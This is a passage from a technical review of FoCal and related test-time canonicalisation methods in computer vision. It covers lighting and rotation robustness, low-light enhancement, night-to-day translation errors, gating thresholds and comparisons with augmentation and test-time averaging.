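It is also unclear how often colour casts cause errors in practice. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy while one property of the picture varied at a time. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) gives these results for OpenAI's CLIP and for a version trained on two billion pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images:

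| What varied | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on LAION |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| Colour of the light | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Background | 23.6% | 26.8% |
| Size | 18.4% | 18.2% |
| Pose | 16.0% | 15.9% |

Changing the colour of the light lowered the two models' accuracy by at most 1.8 points, while changing the pose halved it. The colour changes in that test may have been weaker than FoCal's, whose extreme cases are far from what a camera with automatic white balance normally produces. Either way, a gain of 15 points on the strongest synthetic shifts does not mean that accuracy on ordinary photographs would improve much.

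The closest follow-up, *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, has not repeated the experiment either. It did not test lighting changes, so its ranking of scores may not hold for them.

### Typical light is not neutral light

Colour constancy is a related problem in photography. The task is to estimate the colour of the light in a scene and remove it, so that white paper looks white. Singhal and colleagues tested FoCal on this problem with the RCC dataset. They measured error as the angle between the estimated and true colours of the light, each treated as a vector with red, green and blue components.

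Angular errors are hard to picture, so the last column of the table gives the shortfall in blue that would produce the same error in a neutral light if red and green were correct.

| Method | Median error | Equivalent shortage of blue |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised method of Barron and Tsai (2017) | 1.3° | 5% |
| FoCal | 6.4° | 22% |
| Grey-world | 9.97° | 33% |

The grey-world method assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey and scales the three colour channels until they do. It fails on a close-up of a lawn because it corrects the green of the grass as if it came from the light. FoCal performs better than grey-world but far worse than the supervised method, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

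They attribute the gap to FoCal's aim of finding a picture with typical lighting, which is often coloured. People post photographs of red sunsets and of birthday cakes lit orange by candles. A fully neutral version of the cake picture, with a pure white tablecloth, might look less like other photographs of birthday cakes and so have a higher energy. The orange version may well be the better input for a classifier trained on web photographs, but it is a mistake for someone who wants to know the tablecloth's true colour.

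FoCal's score in this test may also be partly due to the narrow search range. Singhal and colleagues let both log-chrominances vary only between −0.7 and −0.3, so the correction can only make red and blue between 1.35 and 2.01 times as strong relative to green. Every correction in that range is within about 10 degrees of the middle one. If the true answers lie in the range, a program that ignored the photograph and always picked the middle correction would be off by at most about 10 degrees. Comparing FoCal with this constant guess would show how much the energy contributes, but Singhal and colleagues do not report that comparison. The diffusion energy also had the unexplained negative weight in this test, which is another reason to draw only weak conclusions from the result.

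Colour can be ambiguous in the same way as a handwritten 6 or 9. Suppose a pixel on a lime has red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. Doubling the red gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which is the yellow of a lemon, and FoCal's range for colour shifts is wide enough to allow this. On a plain black background, nothing in the picture would reveal the change. On a white plate, the same correction would turn the plate pink, which might raise the energy enough for FoCal to reject it. The surroundings therefore help with colour much as the ground and sky help with rotation. A classifier that ignores every colour shift cannot use colour to tell some objects apart.

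### Turning off the sun in a virtual street

Night changes more than the overall colour and brightness. Sunlight and its shadows disappear, and lamps light small areas from new directions. To produce such changes, FoCal relies on a relighting model. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *UrbanIR*, reconstruct a street from a single daytime video taken from a car. For every point in space, their model learns how solid it is, which way its surface faces, what kind of thing it belongs to and its albedo, the colour it has regardless of the light. It also estimates the direction and strength of the sunlight. The colour of a point is then

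$$C = A\,(L_{\text{sun}}\, D\, V + L_{\text{amb}})$$

where $A$ is the albedo, $L_{\text{sun}}$ the sunlight and $L_{\text{amb}}$ the general light from the sky. $D$ is larger when the surface faces the sun, and $V$ is 1 if the point is in the sun and 0 if something blocks it.

With sunlight of 1.5, sky light of 0.3 and $D = 0.8$, a patch of road with an albedo of 0.5 has a value of 0.5 × (1.5 × 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.75 in the sun. In the shadow of a tree, its value is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. To simulate night, the program sets the sunlight to zero and adds street lamps and car headlights.

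This works only if the model has separated the shadow from the road. If it treated the tree's shadow as dark asphalt, the shadow would remain at night. Lin and colleagues therefore use a shadow detector during training. Where the detector marks a pixel as shadow, something must block the sun from that surface, which also gives the model information about parts of buildings that the camera never captured. They also assume that the ground has roughly the same albedo everywhere.

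Singhal and colleagues used versions of this model already trained on the KITTI driving videos to render 2,000 pairs of day and night frames. They computed CLIP's energy for each frame with the single class "street". The day frame had the lower energy in 91% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

They also scored blends of a day frame and a night frame in varying proportions. The lowest-energy blends clustered near the day end. The graph's caption gives 5,000 pairs for this test, but the text mentions only 2,000 rendered pairs and gives no reason for the difference.

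These results show that the energy separates rendered days from rendered nights, but not that it does so because daylight is more typical. The day frame closely follows the original video, while the night frame is simulated and may contain errors in shape, shadow or lamp light. CLIP might match the night frame to "street" less well because it looks artificial, because it is dark, or both. Comparing real day and night photographs of the same streets would separate these explanations.

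The pairs may also be less varied than you would expect from their number. Lin and colleagues used seven clips from the KITTI-360 collection, each of about 100 images. If the trained versions cover the same clips, the 2,000 pairs show a few streets from many neighbouring positions.

More important, Singhal and colleagues tested only which frame the program chose, not whether CLIP names objects more accurately or SAM outlines them better in the chosen frames. The program also never had to turn a real night photograph into a day picture, because the day version was always available. Yet the published paper's abstract lists day–night changes among the transformations for which FoCal "significantly boosts robustness". The experiment is evidence that the program tends to choose day frames, but not that this choice helps a downstream model.

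### How current models cope with the dark

SAM seems to cope fairly well with low light and bad weather. *PGE-SAM* (2026) tested it on LIS, a set of 2,230 real low-light photographs of everyday objects, indoors and outdoors. SAM's masks averaged 78.1% intersection over union, compared with 80.6% for a version whose internal features the researchers had adapted to poor images. The adapted version also followed the outlines more closely. On another 554 real photographs, taken in rain, fog, snow and varying light, SAM reached 92.3% without adaptation.

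It is unclear from these figures how much of SAM's error on LIS is due to darkness, because small or thin objects also lower the score in daylight. SAM's prompts also make it less sensitive to poor images, as in the rotation tests.

Published tests of an unmodified CLIP on real night photographs are hard to find. The closest evidence is for larger vision-language models, which Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested in *DarkQA* with about 9,400 multiple-choice questions on indoor scenes, such as which room a picture shows or what colour an object is. They darkened the pictures in five steps, from a quarter of the original light to 1/512, and added the kinds of noise that a camera sensor produces in the dark. The noise in these artificially darkened pictures was much closer to that of real low-light photographs than the noise in pictures that were simply dimmed.

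Accuracy fell steadily for every model. At the two darkest levels, some models scored around 30 to 35%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. On the darkest pictures, some did worse than GPT-4 did when answering the questions without seeing any picture. Dimming alone reduced accuracy, and noise reduced it further. Canonicalisation can undo pure dimming, apart from rounding errors, by multiplying every pixel by one constant, but the same multiplication amplifies any noise.

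At the darkest level, the models erred mostly by missing objects that were present. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B missed 89% of them, but falsely reported only 5% of absent objects. It also answered "black" to 88% of the questions about colour, although black was correct for only 15%.

GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, was less affected. On open questions about similar scenes, its score fell from 75.0% in good light to 66.8% at the second-darkest level, while people's fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones may lose even less. As with unusual poses, smaller models and encoders seem to need correction more than the best general models do.

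### Brightening the picture first

Low-light enhancement is the nearest practical equivalent of FoCal's contrast search. An enhancer brightens a dark picture, usually by a different amount in each region, and passes it to an unchanged model. A single exponent is too crude for most night scenes. Suppose a street scene has a road with a pixel value of 0.05 and two details under a lamp with values of 0.8 and 0.9. An exponent of 0.3 makes the road visible by raising it to 0.41, but shrinks the difference between the two details from 0.10 to 0.03. It also amplifies noise on the road, so pixels that varied between 0.04 and 0.06 now vary between 0.38 and 0.43.

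Park and colleagues found that enhancing images before giving them to a vision-language model improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the three milder ones, which go down to 1/64 of the original light. The models could apparently still extract the information they needed at these milder levels, and the enhancer's side effects did more harm than the darkness. Enhancement never restored accuracy to its level in good light.

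*From Enhancement to Understanding* (2025) has the broadest comparison on real night photographs. It tested 20 enhancers, counting retrained versions separately, by applying them to the input of three models trained on normally lit pictures: a ResNet-18 that sorted dark photographs into ten classes, a YOLOv3 that detected faces in dark streets, and a RefineNet that segmented night-time driving scenes. The table shows some of the results, along with picture quality on LSRW, a set of dark photographs with well-lit counterparts. Quality is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the enhanced picture is closer to the well-lit one.

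| Enhancer | Classification accuracy | Face detection (mAP) | Street segmentation (mIoU) | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 10.8 | 11.4 | – |
| LIME | 14.1% | 11.0 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| Retinexformer | 52.8% | 16.4 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| LightenDiffusion | 57.4% | 16.3 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| Zero-DCE | 57.8% | 15.9 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Zero-DCE++ | 59.9% | 15.2 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| The paper's own method | 60.9% | 16.9 | 20.1 | 18.4 |

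All 20 enhancers improved face detection and segmentation, but seven lowered classification accuracy. LIME, a traditional method without a trained network, cut classification accuracy from 53.2% to 14.1%. The largest gain in classification was 7.7 points. Segmentation improved the most in relative terms, but those results come from only 34 images, and even the best score is too low for most uses.

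Better-looking pictures did not always produce better recognition. LightenDiffusion's images were closer to the well-lit originals than Zero-DCE++'s but led to worse classification. When the researchers removed from their own method the loss that keeps a picture's meaning in line with its caption, picture quality rose slightly and classification accuracy fell. *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) describes the same mismatch across the wider literature. This supports FoCal's approach of choosing a picture by how models respond to it, since choosing by visual quality can select the wrong one.

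An older experiment had the opposite outcome for segmentation. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) also placed enhancers in front of a RefineNet trained by day and tested it on Dark Zurich, a set of real night-time street scenes:

| Processing of the night image | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| CLAHE (evens out local contrast) | 23.0% |
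| MBLLEN (low-light enhancer) | 22.4% |
| Zero-DCE (low-light enhancer) | 17.9% |
| CycleGAN (translates night into day) | 7.2% |

Zero-DCE lowered the score by 10.6 points on Dark Zurich but raised it by 5.2 points in the 2025 comparison, which used the same type of segmenter. The choice of images may explain much of the difference. Street scenes at night often contain overexposed areas as well as underexposed ones, so *From Enhancement to Understanding* selected night scenes that resemble ordinary low-light photographs. RefineNet was also failing almost completely on those 34 images, so its score had little room to fall. On Dark Zurich it started from a higher score, and the side effects of processing outweighed the benefits.

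The 2020 study attributes the losses to a mismatch between the processed night images and the daytime images used to train the segmenter. An enhanced night street is brighter but still has lamp light, noise and black patches that daytime photographs lack. In canonicalisation terms, brightening moved the image along its orbit but not into the training distribution. Training the segmenter on synthetic night images worked much better, scoring 40.2%.

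Newer enhancers may do better. *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) fed its enhanced images directly into models for street segmentation, face detection and object detection. It reports clearer recognition of buses and vegetation, and more accurate bounding boxes than other enhancers produced in very dark and high-contrast scenes. It also emphasises avoiding overexposure around bright lamps, which is one of the difficulties of real night streets. However, beating other enhancers is a weaker result than beating the unprocessed image, which several enhancers have failed to do.

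FoCal's energy could in principle help with this choice. A program could score the original photograph and the outputs of several enhancers, then pass on the image with the lowest energy. If the score were reliable, the program would reject a result as bad as LIME's. Singhal and colleagues did not try this, and noise makes the outcome hard to predict, because an image that has lost both noise and detail to smoothing could have a low diffusion energy.

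### When translation adds or removes objects

Translating night into day takes more than brightening, because the program has to supply colours and details that the camera did not record. CycleGAN, the translator that did so badly on Dark Zurich, learns from separate sets of day and night images, with no pairs that show the same street at both times. It is trained to produce images that look like daytime and that a second network can turn back into the original night image, but an image that meets both conditions can still show the wrong object in place of a dark shape.

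*See Clearer at Night* (2019) placed CycleGAN in front of an unchanged segmenter at test time, the same arrangement as in FoCal. It reports that the translator may turn distant buildings into trees, and that it caused a delay of almost a second for a small 480 × 270-pixel image. In *Dark Side Augmentation* (2023), the night-to-day translator ToDayGAN gave satisfactory results only on the driving dataset its developers had trained it on, and even there it added a car near the middle of a street that had none.

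Recent work on the opposite direction, from day to night, treats such errors as a central problem. Researchers use these translators to make training images, hoping to reuse the labels of the daytime originals. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) points out that a translated picture can look convincingly like night even when its pedestrians are distorted, displaced or missing. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) adds a network that marks invented objects during training and teaches the translator to avoid them. The method needs boxes around the real objects during training, but not in use.

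These examples show why low energy is a poor safeguard. If a translator adds a car to an empty road, the picture matches the word "street" better, so the energy from the day–night experiment could fall because of the error. For a self-driving car, an erased pedestrian is much worse than a dark one that the detector might still have found. The examples don't show how often translators invent or erase objects in real night photographs, which would depend heavily on the translator and the scene.

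UrbanIR avoids part of this risk because it can only relight surfaces it has reconstructed from video, which makes it a good tool for generating test pairs.

### Corrections trained for the task

Some researchers keep the downstream model unchanged but train the correction for recognition. *Recognition-Oriented Low-Light Image Enhancement based on Global and Pixelwise Optimization* (2025) describes an enhancer with one part that adjusts the brightness and colour balance of the whole picture, much as FoCal's formulas do, and another that refines individual pixels. Both parts learn from how well a recognition model performs on the result, and the finished enhancer works as a filter in front of existing models. Like PRLC, it needs training, which FoCal does not, but its correction is suited to the task. It also needs no search when it is in use.

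*Lighting-aware Unified Model for Instance Segmentation* (2026) leaves the picture unchanged and instead corrects a foundation model's internal features for the lighting. It keeps the foundation model frozen and trains a small addition to make the correction, which increases the computation needed to run the model by only a few percent. Because the method never produces a translated picture, it can't introduce a false car into one, but the corrected features can still lead to a wrong mask.

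## Deciding when to transform the image

Because FoCal lowers accuracy on upright photographs, running it on every image pays only if enough of them arrive rotated.

### How many rotated images it takes

Singhal and colleagues do not calculate this share, but their ImageNet scores are enough to work it out. FoCal raised CLIP's accuracy by 6.9 points on randomly rotated images and lowered it by 1.9 on upright ones. If a share $q$ of the images arrives randomly rotated and the rest arrive upright, the average change in accuracy is

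$$6.9q - 1.9(1-q)$$

This is positive when $q$ exceeds 1.9/8.8, or about 22%. One in eight of the random rotations is 0 degrees, so the share of images that are actually turned is seven-eighths of that threshold, or 19%.

| Model | Gain on randomly rotated images | Loss on upright images | Break-even share, randomly rotated | Break-even share, really turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.9 | 1.9 | 22% | 19% |
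| ViT | 12.4 | 6.7 | 35% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 40% | 35% |

For PRLC, with canonicalisers borrowed from smaller datasets, the same calculation gives break-even shares of 66%, 90% and 50% for randomly rotated images.

Most photo collections probably have a much smaller share of turned images than these. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* assumes that only a minority of real inputs are strongly transformed, but does not measure how many. If 2% of the images were turned, applying the correction to every image would lower CLIP's average accuracy by about 1.7 points.

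A better energy would lower the break-even share. With the combined CLIP and diffusion energy, ResNet-50 would gain about 19 points on randomly rotated images, against the loss of about 3 points estimated earlier, so canonicalisation would break even when about 13% of images are rotated.

### Two gates

Lindner and colleagues add two gates to the search. The selection gate scores the original image, and the program searches for a better version only if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The acceptance gate then keeps the new version only if it scores lower than the original.

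Suppose the threshold is 0.20. An image of an upright dog that scores 0.12 goes straight to the classifier. An image of a sideways dog that scores 0.30 triggers a search, which finds the upright version at 0.12 and keeps it. But an image of an upright dog of a rare breed might score 0.25 and also trigger a search. If its upside-down version scores 0.24, both gates allow the program to turn the image upside down.

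The acceptance gate is redundant if the search already includes the unchanged image, as Lindner and colleagues point out. FoCal's eight rotations include 0 degrees, so it had this protection on ImageNet and still turned many upright photographs. Lindner and colleagues also describe a stricter gate, which rescales the scores by their range on a validation set and accepts a new version only if its score is at least 0.1 lower. With that margin, the rare dog would probably stay upright.

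Bayes' rule explains why the margin should depend on how common rotated images are. Suppose the energy is a true negative log-probability, 95% of images arrive upright and the other three quarter-turns share the remaining 5% equally. Turning an image is then the more probable correction only if it lowers the energy by more than

$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05/3} \approx 4.0$$

If only 80% of images are upright, the margin falls to 2.5. FoCal's energy is not in these units, so a user would have to tune the margin on examples.

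The selection gate also saves computation. If each search uses 60 evaluations and the gate flags 5% of images, the average is about four evaluations per image.

In return, this approach loses part of the guarantee. If an upright dog and a slightly tilted copy both score below the threshold, the classifier receives two different pictures. This does little harm if the classifier can recognise the dog in both.

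A fixed threshold also requires scores that are comparable between different photographs, whereas a search only compares versions of the same photograph. An upright photograph of a cluttered street may score worse than a sideways photograph of a dog on a plain lawn, and then no threshold would leave the first unchanged and rotate the second.

### Setting the threshold

Lindner and colleagues choose the threshold on validation images, to which they apply the same transformations as in the test. This requires no labels for the transformed test images, but it does require knowing what kind of distortion to expect. It also helps to know how often it will occur. If a share $p$ of the images will be transformed, the best threshold is the one that maximises

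$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{original}}(\tau) + p\,A_{\text{transformed}}(\tau)$$

where the two $A$s are the accuracies on original and transformed images. Lindner and colleagues knew of no dataset with a realistic mixture, so they report the two accuracies separately.

Correcting every image made results much worse in their tests. The last column below shows the results they compared against, from a classifier trained on transformed examples and tested on original ones.

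| Dataset | Always-on, original inputs | Always-on, transformed inputs | Yardstick, original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST letters and digits | 64.4% | 56.1% | 83.2% |
| ModelNet10 3D objects | 60.6% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

On both datasets, the gates preserved most of the unmodified classifier's accuracy on original inputs and greatly improved its accuracy on transformed ones. Accuracy on transformed inputs stayed below the 56.1% and 59.6% achieved with correction always on, because the selection gate left some of these inputs uncorrected.

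The trade-off was better on MNIST, where accuracy rose substantially on transformed digits and fell only slightly on the originals. On the TU Berlin sketches, a gain on one set came with a loss closer to it in size on the other. Requiring a margin of 0.1 improved the trade-off for sketches but lowered the highest accuracy achievable on transformed sketches.

Lindner and colleagues also needed the margin for a ViT on SI-Score, the set of rotated objects on new backgrounds. They warn that this test may overstate how well the gate works, since the strange backgrounds alone make the images easy to flag.

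A gate can also be useful without canonicalisation. On EMNIST, sending the inputs it flagged to a second classifier trained on transformed examples worked better than correcting them with a learned energy.

### What 95% accuracy means when rotated images are rare

Singhal and colleagues also suggest correcting images only when necessary, and report a preliminary check for this. It compares the energy of the original image with the energies of two copies, one rotated 90 degrees clockwise and the other 90 degrees anticlockwise, and applies a threshold to the difference. The check distinguished upright from non-upright images with 95% accuracy. It requires three energies instead of eight, and because it compares versions of the same photograph, it no longer puts cluttered scenes at a disadvantage against simple ones.

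Upside-down pictures are probably the hardest for this check. In the earlier example, the dog had energies of 1.0 upright, 3.2 and 3.0 on its sides, and 2.1 upside down. The upright image's energy is 2.0 below that of its lower-energy sideways copy, and the upside-down image's is 0.9 below. A threshold of zero would therefore pass both as upright, while a threshold of 1.5 would pass only the upright one.

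The 95% figure is hard to interpret because Singhal and colleagues do not name the dataset or the proportion of upright images. If seven-eighths of the test images were rotated, a program that labelled every image "rotated" would score 87.5%.

Suppose the check misclassifies 5% of rotated images and 5% of upright ones, and 20 photographs in a batch of 1,000 are rotated. It flags 19 of the rotated photographs but also 49 of the 980 upright ones, so 72% of the photographs it flags are upright.

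How much the false alarms matter depends on what the search does to those images. FoCal raises CLIP's accuracy on turned images by about 8.2 points, which gives 1.6 more correct answers on the 19 that the check catches. If accuracy on the 49 wrongly flagged upright photographs falls by only the average 1.9 points, CLIP loses 0.9 correct answers on them, for a net gain of about 0.7. Correcting all 1,000 images would have led to a net loss of about 17 correct answers.

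But the check and the search use the same energy, so they are likely to fail on the same photographs. In the worst case, the search turns every falsely flagged photograph the wrong way. A wrong rotation lowers CLIP's accuracy by about 11.5 points on average, so the false alarms would lose 5.7 correct answers, more than the check gains. The table shows the share of turned images needed to break even in each case.

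| Model | Always on | With the check, average harm from false alarms | With the check, every false alarm turned wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| ViT | 31% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 35% | 2.7% | 8.1% |

Even an imperfect check greatly lowers the break-even share. When rotated images are very rare, a stricter threshold helps further, because avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every rotated image. A threshold that caught only 80% of rotated images but flagged just 1% of upright ones would give CLIP a slight net gain on the batch of 1,000, even in the worst case.

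### Reading the angle from CLIP's features

A small classifier on CLIP's features would take less computation than comparing energies. Qiu and colleagues trained such a classifier, called a linear probe, to tell how far a handwritten character had been turned, from 10 to 90 degrees in steps of 10. They tested it on scripts absent from its training data. It was right 83.1% of the time with CLIP's features and 93.3% with DINOv2's, compared with 11.1% for guessing. With CLIP's features, accuracy was 99.1% at 90 degrees and lowest at 50 degrees, at 68.1%.

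This probe could not replace the search, because it needs the features of the unrotated original as well as those of the rotated copy, and the original is not available at test time. The probe also has no class for 0 degrees, so it cannot label a picture as upright. Even a person could not tell which way up a single character from an unfamiliar script belongs. The result shows that CLIP's features change regularly with the angle, but not that they reveal the angle of a single picture.

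Photographs of familiar things are more promising, because PRLC and EquiOptAdapt already estimate the rotation of a single photograph with little computation. A program can easily make training examples by rotating upright photographs by known angles. A rotation detector can replace the search for known kinds of image, but it may fail on new kinds, as PRLC did.

It might be safer to use the detector only to select which photographs to search, and let FoCal choose the rotation. A false alarm would then waste some computation, but the search could still return the photograph unchanged. If the detector and the energy fail on different photographs, the break-even share should be close to the lower figures in the table.

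### Choosing the kind of transformation

A gate for rotation doesn't help if the photograph is upright but badly lit. FoCal leaves the choice of correction to the user. Lindner and colleagues likewise assume that the user has specified a set of transformations that includes whatever changed the image.

The program could search each kind of transformation separately and keep the candidate with the lowest energy overall. With FoCal's settings, this needs only 55 candidates, far fewer than trying every combination. However, it favours the kinds with more candidates, because a longer search has more chances to find a low energy by luck. If all candidates were equally good and their energies varied independently along a bell curve, the lowest of the 8 rotations would be about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the lowest of the 35 colour shifts about 2.1. The program would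 then tend to choose a colour shift for a photograph that has nothing wrong with it. Contrast adds another problem, because fading a picture towards grey can lower its energy.

A separate margin for each kind of transformation could compensate for both effects. The program could also repeat the process until no search improves the energy by more than its margin. For example, it could rotate a dark, sideways photograph and then brighten it. Neither paper tests such a scheme, and the order of corrections might matter, as it does in ITS.

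### Letting a vision-language model choose

A vision-language model with image-editing tools could decide whether to rotate or brighten an image. It would have to detect the problem, choose an operation and evaluate the result.

Models seem weakest at predicting what an operation will do. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* showed nine models a short string and asked what it would read as after a half-turn. The best model scored 6.1%, and rewording the question or explaining the rotation step by step did not reliably help. In a separate test with pictures, the models had to pick the rotated version of an image from four candidates. They scored between 18% and 26%, while guessing would give 25%.

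A model should therefore rotate the image and process the result, instead of reasoning about what the rotated image would show. FoCal also works this way, generating candidate images and then scoring them.

Asking a model whether an image is rotated is an unreliable way to decide when to transform it, because the wording can change the answer. Qiu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B whether one character was a rotated copy of another. With a yes-or-no question, it accepted 13% of true pairs and rejected 95% of false ones. When it had to choose between two written descriptions, it accepted 89% of true pairs but rejected only 39% of false ones. The change in wording mostly made the model accept more pairs, whether or not they matched. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed with the wording.

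Some of the weakness may be easy to fix with training. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with simple descriptions and no examples of rotation. Its accuracy on rotated sketches rose from 56.4% to 90.8%. Neither study let a model edit a picture and look again, so they tested abilities that self-correction would need but did not measure how often it would succeed.

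### When the orientation or the light is the message

Sometimes a transformation changes what an image means. Turned upside down, the number 18 reads 81, and an arrow pointing left points right. A classifier that ignores half-turns cannot tell these versions apart, just as it cannot tell a handwritten 6 from a 9.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* also collected 68 pictures that can change meaning when turned upside down, including direction icons and drawings that can be read two ways. All nine models recognised the original version more often than the turned one, by 12 to 19 points. If an energy followed the same pattern, it would usually select the original version and lose the other meaning. Neither gate would prevent this, because turning the picture back to its original version would lower the score.

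A person who has fallen is a more serious case. Suppose a camera in a care home crops a box around each person and passes it to a classifier that detects falls. A search over rotations may turn the crop until the person appears to be standing, and the classifier then misses the fall. Using an image of the whole room would give the search more evidence, since turning the person upright would put the floor on its side, but the energy might still be lower with the person upright.

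The same can happen with light. FoCal favours day frames over night ones, which may help a model recognise a parked car but would mislead a model that has to decide whether to switch on the headlights.

Whether to transform the image therefore depends on the question as well as the picture. A program can use the canonical view to identify an object and the original to check whether anyone has fallen. It can also report the rotation it applied. The canonical view and the rotation together preserve all the information in the original, apart from any cropped corners. If the program rotated an image of a person by 90 degrees, a fall detector can treat that as a warning, but it still needs other evidence, such as the walls of the room or a motion sensor, to rule out a tilted camera.

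## Comparison with retraining, averaging and adapting the model

Canonicalisation has several competitors. Data augmentation and equivariant networks deal with rotation or lighting during training, and test-time augmentation (TTA) averages predictions over transformed copies. Test-time adaptation adjusts some of the model's parameters to the images it receives. Diffusion-based cleaning has an image generator repaint the input before the model sees it. These methods differ in what they require of the user:

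| Method | Images needed | Access to the model | When the user must name the transformation | Extra computing per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | full training set | weights | before training | none |
| Equivariant network | full training set | a new architecture | before designing the network | depends on the design |
| TTA | none | outputs | at test time | one run of the model per copy |
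| FoCal | some labelled images for tuning | outputs | at test time | CLIP, and sometimes Stable Diffusion, for every candidate |
| Nearest-neighbour canonicaliser | stored training images and a labelled validation set | internal features | at test time | about 60 runs of the model |
| Test-time adaptation | none | weights and gradients | often not at all | one or more training steps |
| Diffusion-based cleaning | none, given a trained generator | outputs | not at all | many runs of the generator |

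### Averaging over rotated copies

TTA is the closest competitor because it also leaves the model unchanged. Singhal and colleagues compared it with FoCal on rotated images, using CLIP as the classifier:

| CLIP on rotated images | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65.4% | 50.6% | 93.4% |
| TTA | 82.8% | 61.7% | 96.6% |
| FoCal | 93.7% | 76.2% | 97.5% |

FoCal leads because it uses the eight copies differently, not because it does more computing. It ran without the diffusion model in this comparison, and the published figure for both methods is 2.6 trillion operations per image.

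Suppose CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the upright copy, 50% on the two copies tilted by 45 degrees, and 10% on the other five, for an average of 30%. If CLIP gives "frog" 60% on each of those five copies, "frog" averages at least 37.5% and wins. But if CLIP favours a different animal on each of the five, no wrong answer averages much above 10%, and "dog" wins. Averaging therefore removes errors that differ from copy to copy but keeps those that the bad copies share. A program that picks the upright copy answers "dog" in both cases.

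On STL10, the gap between TTA and FoCal nearly closes because CLIP already labels 93.4% of the rotated images correctly, which leaves few errors for either method to remove. For most pictures, CLIP must also label nearly all eight copies correctly, so the few wrong labels don't change the result. TTA removed about half of CLIP's errors on both CIFAR10 and STL10, while FoCal removed 82% on CIFAR10 and 62% on STL10.

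Unlike canonicalisation, averaging doesn't use an energy function to choose a view, so it can't fail by choosing a bad one. If it covers a whole finite group, such as the four quarter-turns, its output is exactly invariant to that group and doesn't change abruptly when the image changes slightly. For continuous transformations, it can cover only a sample. Kim and colleagues note that exact averaging is often intractable in this case and may include out-of-distribution versions of the input.

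Whether selection beats averaging depends on the score used to select. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* reports that averaging over 16 rotations raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 54.9% on SI-Score, the set of rotated objects on new backgrounds. Selecting one rotation by logit energy barely helped, while selecting by nearest neighbours reached 60.7%. A user without a score that works on their own images may therefore do better with averaging.

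### Training on transformed examples

Lindner and colleagues compared their canonicaliser with models trained on distorted examples. The first pair of columns below shows a classifier trained with augmentation. The second pair shows an ordinary classifier preceded by a canonicaliser whose scoring network was trained on distorted examples. The last pair shows their best canonicaliser without such training, with correction always on.

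| Dataset | Augmentation: original | Augmentation: transformed | Trained score: original | Trained score: transformed | Untrained score: original | Untrained score: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 95.1% | 89.8% |
| EMNIST letters and digits | 83.2% | 82.1% | 76.7% | 75.6% | 64.4% | 56.1% |
| TU Berlin sketches | 42.4% | 40.7% | 35.0% | 31.2% | 34.0% | 28.1% |
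| ModelNet10 3D objects | 80.1% | 83.9% | 70.1% | 68.2% | 60.6% | 59.6% |

The canonicaliser in the last pair was more accurate on transformed inputs than the other training-free methods compared, including TTA and ITS. Training with data augmentation beat it on all four datasets, by 9 percentage points on MNIST and 26 on EMNIST. Equivariant networks did better still, with 83.9% accuracy on transformed EMNIST characters and 87.8% on rotated 3D objects.

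Much of the shortfall on characters comes from the score. A trained score closed 93% of the gap to augmentation on MNIST and 75% on EMNIST, although the classifier behind it had never seen a distorted example. It closed only about a third of the gap on the 3D objects and a quarter on the sketches. The comparison somewhat favours the trained score, because its search tried three to four times as many candidates, using a smaller network to limit computation.

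Augmentation may also teach a classifier distinctions that no search can supply. A network trained on rotated digits can learn small differences between an upside-down 6 and a 9, such as the shape of the stem. A canonicaliser searches for an orientation in which the digit looks typical, so it may produce either a 6 or a 9.

By contrast, FoCal was more accurate on rotated photographs than classifiers trained with rotation augmentation. It led by 0.6 to 8.1 points in all six comparisons on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. On upright STL10 images, the classifiers trained with augmentation were 1.9 points ahead. However, the classifiers used with FoCal came from PRLC's joint training, so the test doesn't compare training with no training. Singhal and colleagues also took the augmentation figures from an earlier paper by Mondal and colleagues, but ran the rest themselves.

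The two papers' tasks also differ. FoCal had to choose among eight rotations of a photograph, using a large CLIP model to score them. Lindner and colleagues' search had to undo a combination of rotation, shear and scaling on characters and sketches, using features from a small classifier. Augmentation seems hardest to beat when the distortions are complicated and no strong outside model is available to score the candidates.

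Singhal and colleagues made one direct comparison, using a ResNet-32 that they trained on CIFAR10 for 100 epochs. On rotated images, it scored 72% with augmentation alone, 72.1% with FoCal alone and 73.2% with both. Combining them makes sense because augmentation could help the model classify images that FoCal rotates incorrectly. But the gain is small, and they report no repeated runs. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives an accuracy of 72% a standard error of about 0.45 points. They leave a rigorous study to future work.

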